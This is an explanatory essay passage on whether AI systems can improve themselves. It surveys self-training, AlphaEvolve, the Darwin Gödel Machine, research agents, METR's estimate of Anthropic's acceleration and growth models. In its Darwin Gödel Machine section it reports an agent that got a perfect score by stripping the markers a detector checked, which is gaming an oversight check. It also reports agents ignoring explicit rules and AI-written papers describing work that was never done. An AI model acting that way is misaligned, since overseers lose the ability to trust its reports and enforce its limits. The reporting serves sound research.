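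There is less reason to expect size to remove the generator's limits. A larger starting model usually has a larger stock of rare successes that training can make common, so it can improve further before they run out. But Yue and colleagues still saw the starting model pull ahead of the trained one at 32 billion parameters. ProRL reported new abilities in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters after long and varied training, so the length and variety of training may matter more than size.

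Self-training also kept improving models for longer in an experiment on labeling aerial and satellite images than in the runs on text. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), an AI agent started with six image tiles labeled by people and 4,194 unlabeled ones. It trained a model on the six, used it to label the rest, and trained a new model on all of them. It repeated this for eight generations, each time using the best model so far to label the tiles. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, rose in every generation, from 56.7 to 61.9. The best model trained on the six tiles alone had scored 52.9.

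The agent received a score for each model it submitted, and these scores were outside input because they depended on labels it could not see. The experiment shows that training on self-made labels need not level off after two or three rounds when independent scores determine what to keep, though it doesn't show how the loop would have done without them. The agent also wrote scripts that picked the next teacher and started the next generation, and the scripts ran the last generation by themselves.

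## 2025 and 2026: AI systems that do AI research

People told the satellite-image agent which score to raise, but it did most of the work itself. AI companies now give such agents much of the work of building new models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, up from a few percent before February 2025.

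This development loop is far from closed. It still takes in:

- direction from people, who choose the problems, decide which results to trust and judge when an approach is a dead end;
- data from outside, on which AI companies spend billions of dollars a year, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports;
- computing power, on which they spend tens of billions;
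- reactions from users, who show whether a model that scores better on tests is also more useful.

It is harder to say whether experiments count as outside input. When an agent trains a small model to test an idea, the code, the data and the random numbers determine the result, much as the moves and the rules determine the winner of a Go game. A closed process with enough computing power could therefore run the experiment itself, unlike a biology experiment that needs real cells. It still couldn't learn from such experiments what users will want.

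### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to improve computer programs. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that can score any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from a database and shows them to DeepMind's Gemini models along with their scores.
3. The models propose changes to the code.
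4. The evaluator runs and scores the new version. The database keeps a varied set of good programs, which makes the search less likely to get stuck at one local peak.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that takes 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the evaluator scored each version of the program by how few multiplications its best method needed. One version found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can verify it by multiplying out the formulas.

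DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. For Google's data centers, it found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing power. People had built the evaluator, a simulator, from records of real workloads, so AlphaEvolve's endowment included much of the information it needed about the data centers.

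AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to propose changes, made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%, which is a small self-improvement. If AlphaEvolve found one such saving a year, halving the training time would take 69 years.

A later system, TTT-Discover, also trains its language model during the search, so the model learns from its own attempts at the problem. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how TTT-Discover made a program used in protein prediction over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled those of the best people, "but executed better."

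Some human contributions to AI research have changed the approach. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a new training method called Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. AI systems have helped with four of the improvements since then. This contrast is weak evidence that AI lacks deeper ideas, because people worked on the problem first, when large speedups were easier to find.

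### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025 by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its name comes partly from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

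The system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a record of a task it failed, and has it modify its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Later agents can therefore build on lower-scoring versions, which allows the search to leave a local peak, where every small change lowers the score.

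After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had started writing several solutions and choosing among them. A version that always built on the newest agent made much less progress, although it had the same outside input. As in POET, keeping old work and returning to it helped avoid a plateau.

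The language model inside the agent never changed, so all the improvement came from the code around it. People also supplied the evaluator, since each bug came with tests programmers had written. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from inventing results for tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector looked for. EURISKO's H59 had cheated in a similar way, and Lenat's remedy of putting code out of the program's reach would have helped here too.

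### Agents with open research questions

Agents can do very well when people have chosen the problem and how to score it. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, but they spent a combined 800 hours, many more than the researchers, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the question and written the scoring rubric. Their best method did not work as well on full-sized models.

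Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks without a score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not have read the answers, and the original researchers graded the papers the agents wrote. The agents could do the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers.

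The agents' records show why. They misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a design was inadequate, lost track of their resources and did not back out of dead ends. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed. A second model in a different setup failed in the same ways. Many of these are faults in the evaluator. An agent that cannot recognize a dead end, for example, will spend any extra time on it.

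Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The graders had also just answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred work that resembled their own, but they were in a good position to spot a serious mistake.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research institute Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent any training technique that matched the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). People had published SDPO too recently for the models to have learned about it. In SDPO, a model sees feedback on a failed answer and works out what it would have written with that feedback. Training then teaches it to write that without the feedback. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.

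This is stronger evidence than a rejected paper, because measuring the gain does not depend on a grader's taste. But Epoch AI chose SDPO after people had shown it worked. Many researchers looking for a better training method in the same months presumably found nothing as good. A fair comparison would give human teams the same task, time and computers.

According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 problems in other sciences, such as plasma physics and materials science, with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions that specialists had set. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judged the papers and was also one of the nine systems tested. This is a weakness, although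 scientists agreed with about two-thirds of its verdicts on quality.

More time did not seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours. But these are different systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether working longer would help either one.

Agents do better when they can draw on human experience. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents improve four small language models, with ten hours on one graphics processor per run. They then gave the agents written workflows for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records.

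| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small models before further training | 7.5 |
| Trained by GPT-5.4 alone | 23.2 |
| Trained by GPT-5.4 with human workflows | 26.9 |
| The developers' own trained versions | 51.1 |

The workflows are part of what the agents were given at the start, and record keeping mattered a good deal. In tests on one of the models, agents with all the workflows kept seven improvements, while agents without those for planning and keeping records kept only two. The remaining gap to the developers' versions doesn't show that the agents had reached a limit, because the developers had far more than the agents' ten hours and one processor.

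### Mathematics

In mathematics, a system can check its own proofs exactly. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes them in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. When AlphaProof is stuck on a problem, it generates many variations of it, tries to prove them, and trains on the proofs that the checker accepts. It then returns to the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, whereas the contestants had nine hours for all six. People translated the problems into Lean, but AlphaProof then worked without further help. This is one of the clearest cases of a closed process getting past a point where it was stuck. AlphaProof did this by learning from easier problems it had created, and the checker it had from the start kept it from learning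 mistakes.

A proof checker does not test whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online list of these problems, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. Finding them was useful, just as it is useful for a company to get its unsolved problem to someone who already knows the answer, but GPT-5 had relied on outside input and had not discovered the answers itself.

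The futurist Ramez Naam notes that OpenAI has since reported an AI-generated proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid always have smooth solutions. The million-dollar prize for the answer can be awarded only after a proof has been published and mathematicians have generally accepted it for two years, so no proof from 2026 can have qualified yet. A complete Lean proof would settle most doubts sooner, because anyone can run the checker, but people would still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it.

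The verified results show that language models can discover new mathematics with little or no help once someone has stated the problem. Naam expects such systems to become superhuman wherever a machine can generate unlimited problems and check the answers, but cautions that this would not give them superhuman judgment elsewhere. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a mild example. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

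### How much faster the laboratories are working

The companies' own measures show rapid change. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In one test, Claude had to speed up a program that trains a small model. It made the program about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

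Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The test shows that the newer model improved, but it can't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments when the researchers had made mistakes.

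OpenAI's figures are less impressive. Naam reports that its models completed, without help, 86% of the internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and that length was no greater in July 2026 than over the year so far. The corresponding length for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours on the coding tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The tasks are different, so the gap is not an exact measure of how far tests overstate ability. But it fits with other evidence: *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

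The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

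This estimate relies partly on an index that combines many test scores. The index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

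METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, though computing power kept growing throughout and may still have contributed to progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. At twice the old pace, Anthropic makes an extra year's progress each year, so on this guess AI would account for about 0.8 of that extra year. The 80% figure is a guess because it depends on an estimate of how much human research and computing power contributed, as METR (2026) had warned in July. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

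Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the latest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they are compatible with a doubling. If a little over half of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

Anthropic's own public estimates had been lower. In August 2026 it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put the speedup just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. In September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its published description of Claude Opus 5.5, and it later estimated 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no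 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

These numbers all lie within METR's range of uncertainty, so the two organizations disagree less about the pace than about how to describe it. The description matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for rapid acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

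Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He said that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and might give others "a road map" for going faster. If he is right, the redacted material would be valuable outside input for a rival.

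METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them, among other things. Anthropic's loop had not reached a plateau by October 2026, at least on well-specified tasks. People were still directing the work and new resources were still arriving, so this doesn't show how long the loop would have kept improving without them.

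### Whether faster research leads to faster research

A simple growth model separates a loop that speeds up from one that slows down. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on given hardware, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *S* is proportional to

*R*^λ × *S*^(−β).

Here λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *R* rises in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β is greater than 1.

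Each time the software doubles in quality, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 7 years | about 27 years |
| 1 | equally long | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 0.85 times as long | about 6 weeks | about 2.7 years |

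None of these is a plateau. With a ratio of 0.7, the software improves ever more slowly but without limit, as the fitness of Lenski's bacteria seems to. With a ratio of 1.3, the doublings come so quickly that the model predicts infinite quality after about three and a half years, so some factor missing from the model would have to prevent that.

Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, which doesn't settle which case applies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the effects of advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that the ratio for AI software was about 1.2, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. That range allows for either a rapid takeoff or a long slowdown.

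The model also assumes that only research effort is scarce. If the number of AI researchers doubled while the computers for their experiments stayed the same, progress might be only 1.4 times as fast, which would make λ about 0.5 instead of 1. With the β from the last row of the table, the ratio would fall from 1.3 to 0.65, and an accelerating loop would slow down.

We can't work out the ratio from METR's finding either. Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that each extra five points on its index roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. If so, task length grows exponentially even when the index rises steadily, and a faster rise means shorter doubling times. But a single invention, such as a much better coding agent, could also raise the pace once without making it keep rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the released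 models alone could fit such a one-time jump, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. A few models over a few months are weak evidence for that conclusion. Progress also sped up in 2024, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so a faster pace is not by itself a sign that AI is doing the research.

Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself, and calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He also urges caution because OpenAI's models can finish only short tasks alone. He distinguishes AI that helps human researchers, which already exists, from AI that improves itself with diminishing returns and from a runaway process, which he thinks would need a conceptual breakthrough. He refers readers to a long guide by the economist Tom Cunningham for the many meanings of "recursive self-improvement".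 Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and his essay came out before METR's assessment.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that models have become central to their own development, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that each additional agent adds less. A researcher may get a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also alike, so many will try the same things. Lazer and Friedman's simulated people had a similar problem when they all copied one early solution.

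Lambert also argues that agents are good at raising a single score, while building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others. He compares this with earlier software for automating the design of AI models, which caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job. METR's results count somewhat against his forecast, because the pace at Anthropic rose instead of staying constant. They don't refute it, since he expected a big step in 2026, while people applied the new tools to the easiest problems, and the slowdown only afterwards.

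Anthropic responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden breakthroughs. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect faster progress between breakthroughs, but not to expect breakthroughs. Anthropic also describes a future in which more data and computing power stop producing better judgment, and progress needs a new idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models. It thinks this is unlikely because none of its measures have leveled off so far. But those measures are as poor a guide to what comes next as Tierra's first billion instructions were.

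### Data and feedback from the world

The argument about data is closest to Kelly's complaint about thinkism. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research center, told Transformer that AI cannot master all of AI research by thinking, because much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down. Some of it is known only to people who run huge computing clusters or manufacture chips, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their job aloud, Reed would expect recording to take months before training could begin, and the first attempt to fail.

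Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI developers, sees the shortage as a supplier. Some of his tasks train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and only a few experts are good enough at such attacks to design these tasks. He warns that people who try to produce tasks too quickly will "just produce slop." McIntyre benefits if tasks are hard to make, because he sells them, but he also knows how long they take to make.

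Models can write their own practice tasks in mathematics and programming, but skeptics argue that this is harder for messy situations, because a model needs real examples to understand such a situation well enough to write realistic ones. A mild form of this problem appeared in R-Zero, whose answers became less reliable as the problems it wrote got harder.

Davidson thinks that better learning methods will make most of this data unnecessary. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less experience than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so much more efficient learning must be possible. If automated researchers found such a method in the digital world, they might need only a small amount of real data to confirm that it worked elsewhere. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data they still lack.

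The teenager is a weaker example than it seems. Before the first lesson, a 16-year-old has spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and watching other people, with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The 20 hours are only the new input a learner needs after that head start. But current models also have a huge head start, and it may be possible to use it much better than they do. The example shows that a better learner needs less outside input in each new field, but not how much input it takes to make such a learner.

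Self-driving cars give some idea of how slow real-world feedback can be. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play millions of games against itself without harming anyone. Self-driving cars have to learn on roads, where mistakes are dangerous, and after decades of work they still operate only in some places. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect other applications to be similarly slow. An automated AI researcher has an advantage over cars because it can test most of its ideas on a computer, but the models it builds will still have to work for people in the real world.

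Davidson and his critics disagree mainly about how much real data a good learner needs. Both sides expect new discoveries to be necessary, but they differ on whether automated researchers would make them within months or take five to 20 years. They agree that some experiments cannot be hurried. An AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow aging, unless it found an earlier sign that a medicine was working. It would then need enough real patients to show that the sign was reliable.
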